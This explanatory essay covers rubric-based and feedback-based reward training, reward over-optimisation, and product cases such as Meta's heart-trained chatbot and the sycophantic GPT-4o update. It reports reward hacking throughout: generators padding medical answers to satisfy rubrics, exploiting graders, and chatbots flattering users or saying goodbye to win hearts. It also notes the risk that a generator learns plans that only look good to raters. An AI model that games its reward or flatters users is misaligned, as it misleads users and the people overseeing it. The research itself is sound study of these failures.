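The choice of questions mattered more than their weights. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. A fixed list of general questions, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. For a patient with severe acidosis, for example, the useful question is whether the response recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

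Good questions take a lot of work to write by hand. HealthBench needed some 48,000 criteria from clinicians for 5,000 conversations. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer, but someone has to supply that answer, and a poem doesn't have one. Viswanathan and colleagues instead showed their model several responses of varying quality and asked how they could fail. Checklists written this way led to a FollowBench score of 75.3, compared with 72.8 for checklists written from the instruction alone. Judging is also slow. Scoring their responses took 92 hours on eight high-end processors. Using 3 scores per question instead of 25 cut this to 32 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

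### Getting the questions from people's comments

The questions can also come from what people have already written. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a project at NVIDIA, started with comments from more than 7,000 people on pairs of chatbot responses. A language model turned each comment into principles with yes-no answers. For example, it extracted "includes inline comments: no" from a remark that some code would be better with inline comments. Wang and colleagues call this binary flexible feedback.

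They use the upvote to show why the principle needs a name. The top comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct.

The model had to quote the part of the comment that supported each answer. The researchers dropped the "partially" answers, which made up 13.8% of the total, and kept a principle only if all three people who commented on a response had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of them, and their majority view agreed with the extracted answer 88.9% of the time. The model therefore chose the questions, based on opinions that people had supplied. The consensus filter also removes much of what is personal in a comment, which makes the data less useful for learning one reader's taste.

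Wang and colleagues trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model and tested how often each picked the better of two responses:

| What the model learned from | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One yes-no question (is it helpful?) | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many questions, with a suitable one for each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Many questions, but only accuracy in the test | 81.9 | 70.9 |

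Asking many specific questions beat asking one general question by 4 to 5 points. But when the model had to judge everything by accuracy, its lead shrank to 2 points on RM-Bench and disappeared on JudgeBench. Much of the advantage therefore came from choosing which question to ask.

Wang and colleagues also used the principles to train a generator with 32 billion parameters. Its score on a newer version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6, while the same generator reached 47.5 when trained with a judge that had learned from comparisons. This test is less controlled, because the judge that applied the principles reasoned at length before answering and the other judge did not.

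### Good marks for bad answers

A generator can satisfy every question and still produce output that people don't want. Viswanathan and colleagues saw this early on, when their model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. They added to every checklist a question about whether the response addressed the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

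*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more serious case in medical advice. After training on a weighted average, the generator's coverage of the items on the list rose by 5 points, but the appropriateness of its answers fell by 28 points, to less than half its original level. One answer advised seeking emergency care only after about two thousand characters. Under a weighted average, adding material can easily turn a no into a yes but seldom does the reverse, so training rewards the generator for adding more.

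Better judges don't fully solve this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three strong language models to compare a medical generator's answers before and after training. The judges preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Because the judges in both studies were language models, measuring how much worse the answers had become would require real patients or doctors. Still, the judges' preferences changed so much without the rubric that a high rubric score is poor evidence of a good answer.

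Developers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the list at each training step, so the generator can't tailor its answers to one fixed set of questions. It also tracks how often the training judge gives a yes that a stronger judge rejects, which helps separate the judge's mistakes from gaps in the list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the questions and their weights as the generator's errors appear, while *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the list before training starts. All three still depend on a person or model finding what the list leaves out.

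### Weights that people can read and change

People can inspect a list of specific questions, which is an advantage over a single score even when the list predicts people's judgements no better. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document about how they should behave, into 329 criteria. Each criterion had its own scoring scale, so the answers weren't all yes or no. They used 89 of the criteria in their experiments.

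They had each of three generators score a set of responses on the criteria and also rank them overall. They then calculated the initial weights that best reproduced the rankings, rather than choosing them by hand. Finally, they trained each generator on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

The weights showed that this reward favoured sycophancy, or agreement with the user's opinions. A single response can't show whether agreement is sincere, so the judge compared each response with responses to the same request without the user's opinion. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, so adjusting one weight doesn't always change only one behaviour.

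The same approach could suit the reader with twenty marked poems. A language model could answer specific questions about each poem, such as whether it rhymes, and the reader's general yes-no judgements could set the weight of each question. If the reader answered the questions instead, eight questions per poem would require 160 answers. However, twenty judgements would be enough to set only a few weights.

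### Written feedback

A written comment can raise a point that nobody thought to put on a list. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much this helps by training one model to write 1,000-word stories and another to plan AI safety experiments. The "expert" for both was a stronger language model, which wrote a detailed assessment and gave a score. A weaker model graded most of the outputs during training and learned from the expert's assessments of a small sample.

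They first trained each generator directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the stories' scores by 39 points and the plans' by 18. The table shows how much of that gain the cheaper methods recovered, and how many times fewer expert assessments they used:

| How the weaker grader learned | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
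| Rubrics or examples in its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on written assessments | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The rubrics helped with stories, but for experiment plans they did no better than the grader's original instructions. Training on the full assessments worked much better, although it also used more of them.

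For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as their largest run. The generator learned to exploit this grader within 200 training steps of every update, so the expert's opinion of the stories fell. A grader trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores, given the same amount of data. The comments therefore seem to matter more than the scores. The scores ran from 0 to 100, so a yes or no would have carried even less information.

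These savings are in the number of assessments, and a method that needs one-twentieth as many saves no time if each one takes 20 times as long. A language model can write a page about a story almost as easily as it can give a score, but a person can't. The expert was also fairly consistent, and its repeated scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points. *Text2Grad* (2025), which turns written criticism into rewards for particular passages, got better results from a model's criticism than from people's. The savings with human experts could be smaller, especially if their comments are short or they disagree with one another. The results also come from only one or two training runs per method.

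## Why can a model that judges well be a poor target for a generator?

When Ye and Benton trained a grader on an expert's scores for short stories, the generator learned to exploit it within 200 steps. The grader may still have judged ordinary stories well. A preference model is most accurate on texts like the ones people judged for its training, and a generator trained to raise the model's score soon stops writing texts like those. It can raise the score by writing something better or by writing something the model overrates, and training doesn't distinguish between the two because it uses only the score.

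Developers usually measure a preference model's accuracy on ordinary outputs. Anyone using it as a target also needs to know how wrong it is about the outputs it scores highest.

### A high score is partly luck

Best-of-n selection shows the problem in its simplest form. Suppose that, for one reader, the quality of a generator's poems is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A preference model's score for a poem is its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This model is a fairly good judge, scoring the better of two random poems higher 75% of the time.

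Now we draw 100 poems and keep the one with the highest score. A perfect scorer would pick the best poem, whose quality averages 2.51. In our scores, quality and error each contribute 1 to the variance, so the standard deviation is √2 and the winning score averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. On average, half of that score comes from quality and half from error, so the winner's true quality averages only 1.77.

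The other 1.77 is error. The errors average about zero across the 100 poems, but a poem that the model overrates has a better chance of winning. Economists call this problem the winner's curse in auctions, where the company that bids the most for an oil field has often overestimated how much oil is there.

| Poems drawn | Winning score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect scorer | KL divergence in nats, at most |
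|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 8.21 |

Sampling more poems always helps in this example. The reader gets 71% of the improvement that a perfect scorer would give, but the score makes the improvement look twice as large as it is.

The last column shows how far selection moves the output from the reference model. If a poem scores higher than a share F of the reference model's poems, best-of-n selection multiplies its probability by n × F^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

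KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, show that this is an upper bound, because tied scores make the true divergence smaller. Yes-no scores tie often. If a reader approves one poem in ten, drawing 27 poems and keeping an approved one if there is one gives a divergence of 1.95 nats, while the formula gives 2.33.

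A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the output is still varied or good. The generator in the first section that always wrote the same poem had diverged by 6.9 nats, about as much as it would by choosing the best of 2,700 poems. If the scorer badly overrates that one poem, a limit of 7 nats won't stop the generator from writing it every time.

### When more selection makes things worse

Only about one in 30,000 normally distributed errors is more than four standard deviations above the mean. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/(2x²), for any x above 1, and that negative errors are just as common. An error above 4 would then occur once in 32 poems, and an error above 50 once in 5,000.

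Among 10,000 poems, the largest error is typically about 85, while the best poem has a quality of only about 4, so the poem with the largest error in its favor gets the highest score. Because the error is unrelated to quality, that poem is close to a random draw, with an average quality of about 0.04. The same scorer would have helped a reader choose from a sample of only ten poems.

Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a generator can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. They also tested actual reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. Heavy tails could therefore make selection fail completely, but there is little evidence that they explain the failures seen so far.

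A more likely cause is that errors depend on the kind of text. Suppose our reader approved several poems with a repeated last line, and none of the twenty repeated it more than twice. A preference model might learn that repetition is good and give a still higher score to a poem that repeats the line forty times, which the reader would hate. The model would overrate every poem of that kind, and a generator could learn to write nothing else.

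### Scores that rise while quality falls

Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where further increases lower the quality people see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements. Having people judge the output at every stage would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised a generator's output against the smaller models and used the large one to check the results.

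The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then, with enough optimisation, fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the large model's score:

best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and β is not the weight on divergence used in earlier sections. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a factor of e², or about 7.4.

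Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. This is discouraging for someone with only twenty marked poems. A KL penalty didn't raise the large model's score at a given divergence, and seemed to work mainly by stopping the optimisation earlier.

These generators are now old and small, and the "person" was itself a reward model. Real people might disagree with a reward model in other ways. If the small models' errors had been independent and normally distributed, like those in the table, true quality would have kept rising. It fell, so their errors must have been worse than that on the texts the generator moved towards. Products that trained on users' reactions later had the same problem with real people.

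Recent theory shows how a weaker KL penalty magnifies errors. In the reweighting formula, training multiplies each text's probability by exp(score/β), where β is again the price of divergence. If the score is the true reward plus an error, this factor splits in two:

exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β)

When the penalty β is 1, a text that the model overrates by 0.5 becomes 1.65 times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly scored text. When β is 0.1, it becomes 148 times as likely. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the impact of errors grows exponentially as the penalty falls. Here, impact means how strongly training favours the overrated texts. The reader's loss needn't grow as fast, because a generator that already writes only overrated texts can't get much worse.

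Monteiro Paes and colleagues also worked out the largest improvement in score that any method could achieve at a given divergence. It equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the trained generator and the reference model, one in each direction. They can estimate it from the reference model's outputs alone, before any training.

They compared real methods with this limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving safe answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones. Best-of-n selection came close to the limit for every n up to 10,000. Two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain, even with the best settings from an extensive search.

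This is a good result for best-of-n selection only if the reward model matches people's preferences. The experiments measured the reward model's score, so they can't show whether people would have liked the winning summaries. A method that efficiently finds high-scoring texts will also find the ones the reward model overrates.

Averaging several reward models reduces the problem. In the earlier example, averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the quality of the best of 100 poems from 1.77 to 2.24. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as reward models are added, the result approaches what a perfect reward model would give, assuming the models' errors average out to zero. But four models trained on the same reader's marks might all overrate repetition, and averaging them wouldn't correct this. They also note that a reward model can fit people's comparisons perfectly and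 still have very large errors, because a comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is. They suggest collecting the strength of people's preferences as well.

A scorer can also be a poor target without overrating anything. Suppose a model puts every pair of poems in the right order but gives them almost identical scores, such as 0.501 and 0.502. Best-of-n selection works perfectly because it uses only the order. But with β at 0.2, that difference raises the better poem's probability relative to the other's by only half a percent. Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow when the scores of a generator's outputs vary too little, however accurate the reward model is. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can then improve the generator faster. Since the spread depends on what the generator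 writes, the same reward model can be a good target for one generator and a bad one for another.

### Pictures that only a classifier recognises

Image classifiers show how far from ordinary examples a search can go. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) took a network that could recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs. They started with random images and made small changes, keeping those that raised the network's confidence in a chosen label, such as "king penguin". The search produced coloured patterns and images that look like television static. People can't see the labelled object in them, but the network often assigned the label more than 99% confidence.

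The network classified photographs well, but that only required finding features that separate penguins from the other 999 kinds of object, and the right texture or a few edges may be enough. It didn't have to learn that a penguin has one head, because its training photographs didn't include any birds with three heads.

Nguyen and colleagues then added the strange images to the training data under a separate label. This made new ones much harder to find for the photograph classifier, but not for a network that classified handwritten digits. The search kept finding new images that the retrained digit network accepted with near-total confidence.

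Training the classifier differently can prevent this failure. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a classifier trained on altered photographs. At each step of training, software found the small change to each photograph that would most mislead the classifier, and the classifier learned to label the altered photograph correctly. This makes it much harder to raise the score with changes that people can't see. When the researchers searched for images that scored highly for a label, they got recognisable animals and objects. They also used the classifier to fill in missing parts of photographs and turn rough sketches into pictures.

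A judge can therefore serve as a generator if its score depends on the features people see. But the conditions here were favourable. The search started from blurry images drawn from a rough statistical summary of real photographs with that label, and stayed fairly close to them. The classifier had also learned from more than a million photographs, each with one of a thousand labels, and such a label can carry almost 10 bits. It had to recognise a dog, which is easier than judging whether a picture of a dog is good. Nobody has comparable data on one reader's taste in poems, and it is harder to say which small changes to a piece of writing should leave its score unchanged, since changing one word can ruin a joke.

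### Forty hours of folk tunes

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* is an unusually full account of the writer Gwern Branwen's attempt to train a generator on his own taste. From November 2019 to January 2020, he tried to make a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, write folk tunes that he liked better. He had already trained the model on tunes in ABC notation, a text format for music. He adapted code that OpenAI had released for learning from people's comparisons.

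He had started with poems but soon gave up on them because they took too long to rate, and every poem was broken in a different way, so he doubted that a reward model could learn what was wrong from comparisons. Tunes seemed easier because one of their worst faults was endless repetition, which a reward model should detect easily.

In each round, Gwern compared pairs of tunes, listening to about ten seconds of each and picking the better one. A reward model learned from all his choices so far, and reinforcement learning then trained the generator on the reward model's score, a step that eventually took up to a day. He rated some of the new tunes to start the next round. After 23 rounds he had 7,429 comparisons and had spent more than 40 hours listening. He made somewhat fewer judgements than that, because he entered each tie as two comparisons, with one win for each tune.

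Gwern's training kept collapsing. The generator would start to repeat the same note or short phrase, and the reward model would score it highly. He marked these tunes as losers and retrained the reward model, but a day or two later the generator would settle on a different repetitive pattern. The patterns gradually became more complicated. He had weakened the KL penalty early on because it seemed to stop the generator from trying anything new. After he restored it, training stayed stable for a long time and then collapsed suddenly, whereas before it had declined gradually.

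He stopped the last run after about 7,000 steps, before he expected it to collapse. In blind comparisons with the model before preference training, he preferred the trained model's tune 93 times out of 210, which is 44%, although his write-up gives 46%. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this far from half would occur about one time in ten, so the training may have done no harm. But it is very unlikely to have made the tunes much better.

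Gwern used comparisons throughout, so coarse yes-no labels can't have caused this. Disagreement between people can't have either, since he both supplied the ratings and judged the result.

He mainly suspects that the reward model had too little to learn from. OpenAI's researchers used up to 60,000 ratings for some tasks. They also asked people to pick the best of four continuations of the same passage, whereas he compared pairs of unrelated tunes. Because those tunes differed in many ways at once, each of his choices revealed less about what made a tune better.

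He also wonders whether he trained the reward model on the wrong problem. His software automatically failed any tune that wouldn't play or contained a known repetitive pattern. These automatic verdicts made up about 18,000 of the 25,508 comparisons in the final data, so the reward model may have learned mostly about broken notation. He also regrets not testing more training settings. One default in the code had already prevented training for a while, because it gave the lowest score to any output without a full stop, and most tunes in ABC notation don't contain one.

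On this account, the reward model was never very good at judging tunes, even ordinary ones. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a generator is trained against a weak reward model, and leaves open whether a much better one would have worked. Gwern got an immediate improvement from a much simpler change, removing the spaces from the tunes in the original training data.

### Does a generator need the highest score?

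Nguyen's static and Gwern's repeated notes both came from maximizing a score. People disagree about whether good generators work this way, and much of the argument has been about faces.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by Katja Grace, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. If someone described everything people value but left out boredom, for example, the best possible future under that description might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but a model that learns from many photographs of faces doesn't leave out the nose. She points to a website of computer-generated faces, almost all of which look normal. If AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, she thinks it might well carry them out better than she does.

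Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that if you asked such a system for the most facelike image possible, the result wouldn't look very human. Nguyen's experiments make this believable for an ordinary classifier, though results from the robust classifier suggest that it depends on the training. The objection shows that a detector's highest-scoring image can be a bad one, but it doesn't refute Grace's claim that a model trained to imitate faces leaves out nothing important.

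Jacob Cannell, a researcher who writes about brain-like AI, replied that working image generators never search for the most facelike image. A diffusion model learns the distribution of realistic images and samples from it. A second model can steer the samples towards a request. The pictures become bizarre if the steering is given too much weight, so developers choose a lower weight. Larger diffusion models trained on more data produce more realistic pictures.

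The faces on Grace's website come from a generative adversarial network, an older design that does use a judge. One network, the generator, produces images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores highly. Ege Erdil, a forecaster, pointed out that if you stop updating the discriminator and keep training the generator, the generator eventually finds a defect in the discriminator to exploit. Cannell asked why anyone would do that, since the system works well as long as both networks keep learning.

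The discriminator can train a generator well without being a good judge of faces in general. Gwern used one from a successful generator of anime faces to rank real pictures, and found oddities at both the top and the bottom of the list. The discriminator seems to need only to correct the generator's current mistakes.

Erdil answered that nobody freezes the discriminator because everyone knows it would fail, which was his point. Sampling from a learned distribution is safe because it produces more of what was in the data. Finding a plan better than any a person would think of requires going beyond the data, where the judge is untested. He also argued that one bad face in a million hurts nobody and the developer can fix it, but a single bad decision by a powerful system could be a disaster.

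Ronny Fernandez, who liked Grace's analogy, came to see another difference. People can check a face by looking at it, but they can't reliably tell whether a plan will turn out well. A generator could therefore learn to produce plans that look good to the people rating them but turn out badly.

Much of this disagreement is about how strongly to optimize for the score. In the reweighting formula, a high β gives samples close to the reference model's ordinary output, as Cannell describes. As β approaches zero, the generator writes only the highest-scoring text, as in Soares's example. A scorer with moderate errors is good enough for a reader who would be happy with the best tenth of what the generator already writes, because that takes only mild optimization. A reader who wants a better poem than the reference model has ever written needs a scorer that is accurate about poems nobody has seen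 yet.

Cannell's remedy is to keep improving the judge along with the generator. For faces, software can label as many examples as training requires, because every photograph shows a real face and every generated image shows a fake one. Gwern did the same with his tunes, but he had to judge which tune was better himself, at about 200 judgements an hour.

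## What happened when products trained generators on users' reactions?

Gwern had to judge every pair of tunes himself. A company with millions of users constantly gets reactions to its generator's output without paying anyone to judge it. Several companies have used such reactions to train a generator or choose among its outputs.

Having so many reactions makes up for how coarse each one is. But a large number doesn't help when users can't tell whether an output is good, as when a chatbot gives a wrong answer that sounds right, or when they react to something other than quality, such as a friendly tone. Products have run into these problems, and each needs a different remedy.

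### Facebook ads trained on clicks

Facebook advertisers can type in an ad, have a language model suggest variations, and choose up to five versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained this model on whether people clicked. A survey, *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), names Hughes and colleagues as pioneers of the approach. In 2019 they trained an ad generator on click rates predicted by another model.

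Meta learned from past ads in which advertisers had tried several human-written texts with the same picture, title and target audience, so any difference in click rate came from the text or from chance. The researchers kept texts that people had seen at least 2,000 times and made about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher click rate as the winner. Each comparison therefore summarized thousands of yes-no reactions. A model trained to predict click rates directly was worse at ordering similar texts.

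Even with 2,000 views of each text, one with a true click rate of 3.3% will have a higher measured rate than one with a true rate of 3.1% only about 64% of the time. It would take about 62,000 views of each text for the gap to be twice its standard error. Meta's reward model ordered about 57% of new pairs correctly, and some of its apparent mistakes were probably pairs whose measured click rates were in the wrong order by chance.

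A scorer with an accuracy of only 57% can still help. If its errors are normally distributed, as in the earlier example of choosing among 100 poems, a scorer that orders 57% of pairs correctly gets about 22% of the improvement a perfect scorer would give.

The researchers then trained the generator to raise the reward model's score, with penalties for long texts and for moving away from the reference model. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this generator or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. Advertisers with the new generator had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was wide, from just under 1% to about 13%. These advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked the new generator's texts better.

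This is good evidence that very coarse reactions can improve a generator's output. The generator wrote new texts and was compared with another generator that already wrote reasonable ads. The advertisers deserve some of the credit, though, because they picked which suggestions to run and could edit them first.

Training for too long made the texts irrelevant or repetitive, even though the reward model's score kept rising. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose a version of the generator from before the decline.

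The other weakness is that Meta trained on clicks, while advertisers usually want sales. It used clicks because purchases are so rare that their rate is much noisier. The seven million pairs can therefore show very precisely what people click on, but not what they buy. An ad that promises too much might get more clicks without selling more, and the experiment would have missed this because it measured clicks, not purchases.

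### Chatbots selected for long conversations

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried several ways of getting yes-no labels from these conversations without asking anyone to judge them. In the simplest, a reply counts as a yes if the user sends another message and a no if the conversation ends. In another, a reply counts as a no if the user presses the button that asks for a different one. They also used star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies.

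They trained a reward model on these labels and used best-of-n selection to choose each reply. The generator itself learned nothing from users' reactions.

Selecting replies with a reward model trained on 24 million labelled replies made conversations about 50% longer, and each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points. The best system made conversations up to 70% longer. It also raised the share of new users who came back by more than 30%, in tests with groups of at least 10,000 people. More data was still helping at 24 million replies, which suggests that a larger number of labels could mostly make up for their coarseness.

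It is less clear what had improved. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer when they enjoy the replies, which is reasonable for an app meant to entertain. But a conversation can also end because the user has to go to bed, or because the last reply settled the matter, and that reply is then labelled a failure. Feeds ranked by engagement also keep people on a site for longer, although users barely prefer the posts in them.

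### Hearts for cheerful replies

The same reply can be labelled a yes or a no depending on the signal used. Chai's simplest rule would label a goodbye a no, because it is usually the last message in a conversation. In data from Meta's chatbot, however, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

Before choosing hearts, Han and colleagues checked which reactions correlated with continued use of the chatbot. They compared users by the share of replies that got each reaction on their first day. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would make users stay.

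Given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, their reward model, P[Love], scored the first higher 85% of the time. To test whether it could also predict the effect of releasing a new chatbot, they took ten earlier candidate models and compared each one's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would make the score useful for deciding what to release.

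Nobody had trained those ten models to raise P[Love]. To see what would happen when it became a target, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a reward for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and a reward for safety, with a weight of 0.3. They differed in the weight on P[Love]. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

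| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight, a barely statistically significant gain, and by 28% with the aggressive one, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. So the score still predicted the direction of the change in hearts after it became a training target.

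Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a model trained on comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary. If the scores are still on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 is a noticeable but moderate loss, since the helpfulness model would predict that the baseline's reply beats the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

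Replies changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In one, a user kept typing gibberish, and the chatbot replied to each message by saying goodbye and wishing them a good day.

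Han and colleagues warn that using the P[Love] score alone would overweight a narrow dimension, "mainly capturing positive tone". The score was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it was sometimes low for replies that rightly refused a request. They recommend using it alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

The hearts therefore rewarded something other than quality, but users also lacked the information to judge some answers. The researchers read through the training data and found hearts on factual answers that users believed were correct. A user who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't easily tell when the reply is wrong and withhold the heart.

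The coarseness of the feedback seems to have mattered less. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues randomly kept one response from each pair in a public dataset of comparisons and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these separate labels was only 3% less accurate at ordering responses than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap was marginal with more than 100,000 examples. As in the KTO experiments, the labels came from people who had compared two responses, so the test doesn't cover the many users who never press the heart. But the result suggests that richer feedback of the same kind wouldn't have stopped the goodbyes.

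### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

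OpenAI's explanation is more qualified than the common claim that this episode proves training on thumbs-up data produces flattery. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the signals the company uses to teach models how to behave. The post says that in this update "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It doesn't say that the short-term feedback consisted only of thumbs.

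OpenAI's longer post of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem in combination. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI calls this signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

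According to OpenAI's post, the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. OpenAI adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw". It therefore names the thumbs data as a likely contributor but not the sole cause. It gives no weights and doesn't report any results from training the same model without the thumbs data.

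A new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness had 70% of the total weight in the baseline. Adding a reward for hearts with a weight of 0.3 reduced helpfulness's share to 54%, although its weight stayed at 0.7.

OpenAI's checks also failed to stop the release. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy yet and decided to trust the users. In these small trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings.

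OpenAI's account doesn't explain why users approved. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan may believe the praise, or may know it is flattery and enjoy it anyway. The log records the same thumbs-up in both cases, although better information would change only the believer's rating.

### Code suggestions that programmers accept or reject

Programmers can often judge a short suggestion well because they know what they were about to write. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, with over 400 million requests a day to learn from.

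Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is then 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The model couldn't learn this from comparisons, because they don't show when a programmer would rather see no suggestion. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for edits elsewhere in the code.

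Cursor trains its generator directly on programmers' reactions to its suggestions, making the kinds they accept more likely. This method doesn't need a reward model, so the generator has no reward model errors to exploit. But each update changes what the generator suggests, so the next update needs reactions to the current version's suggestions. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next update.

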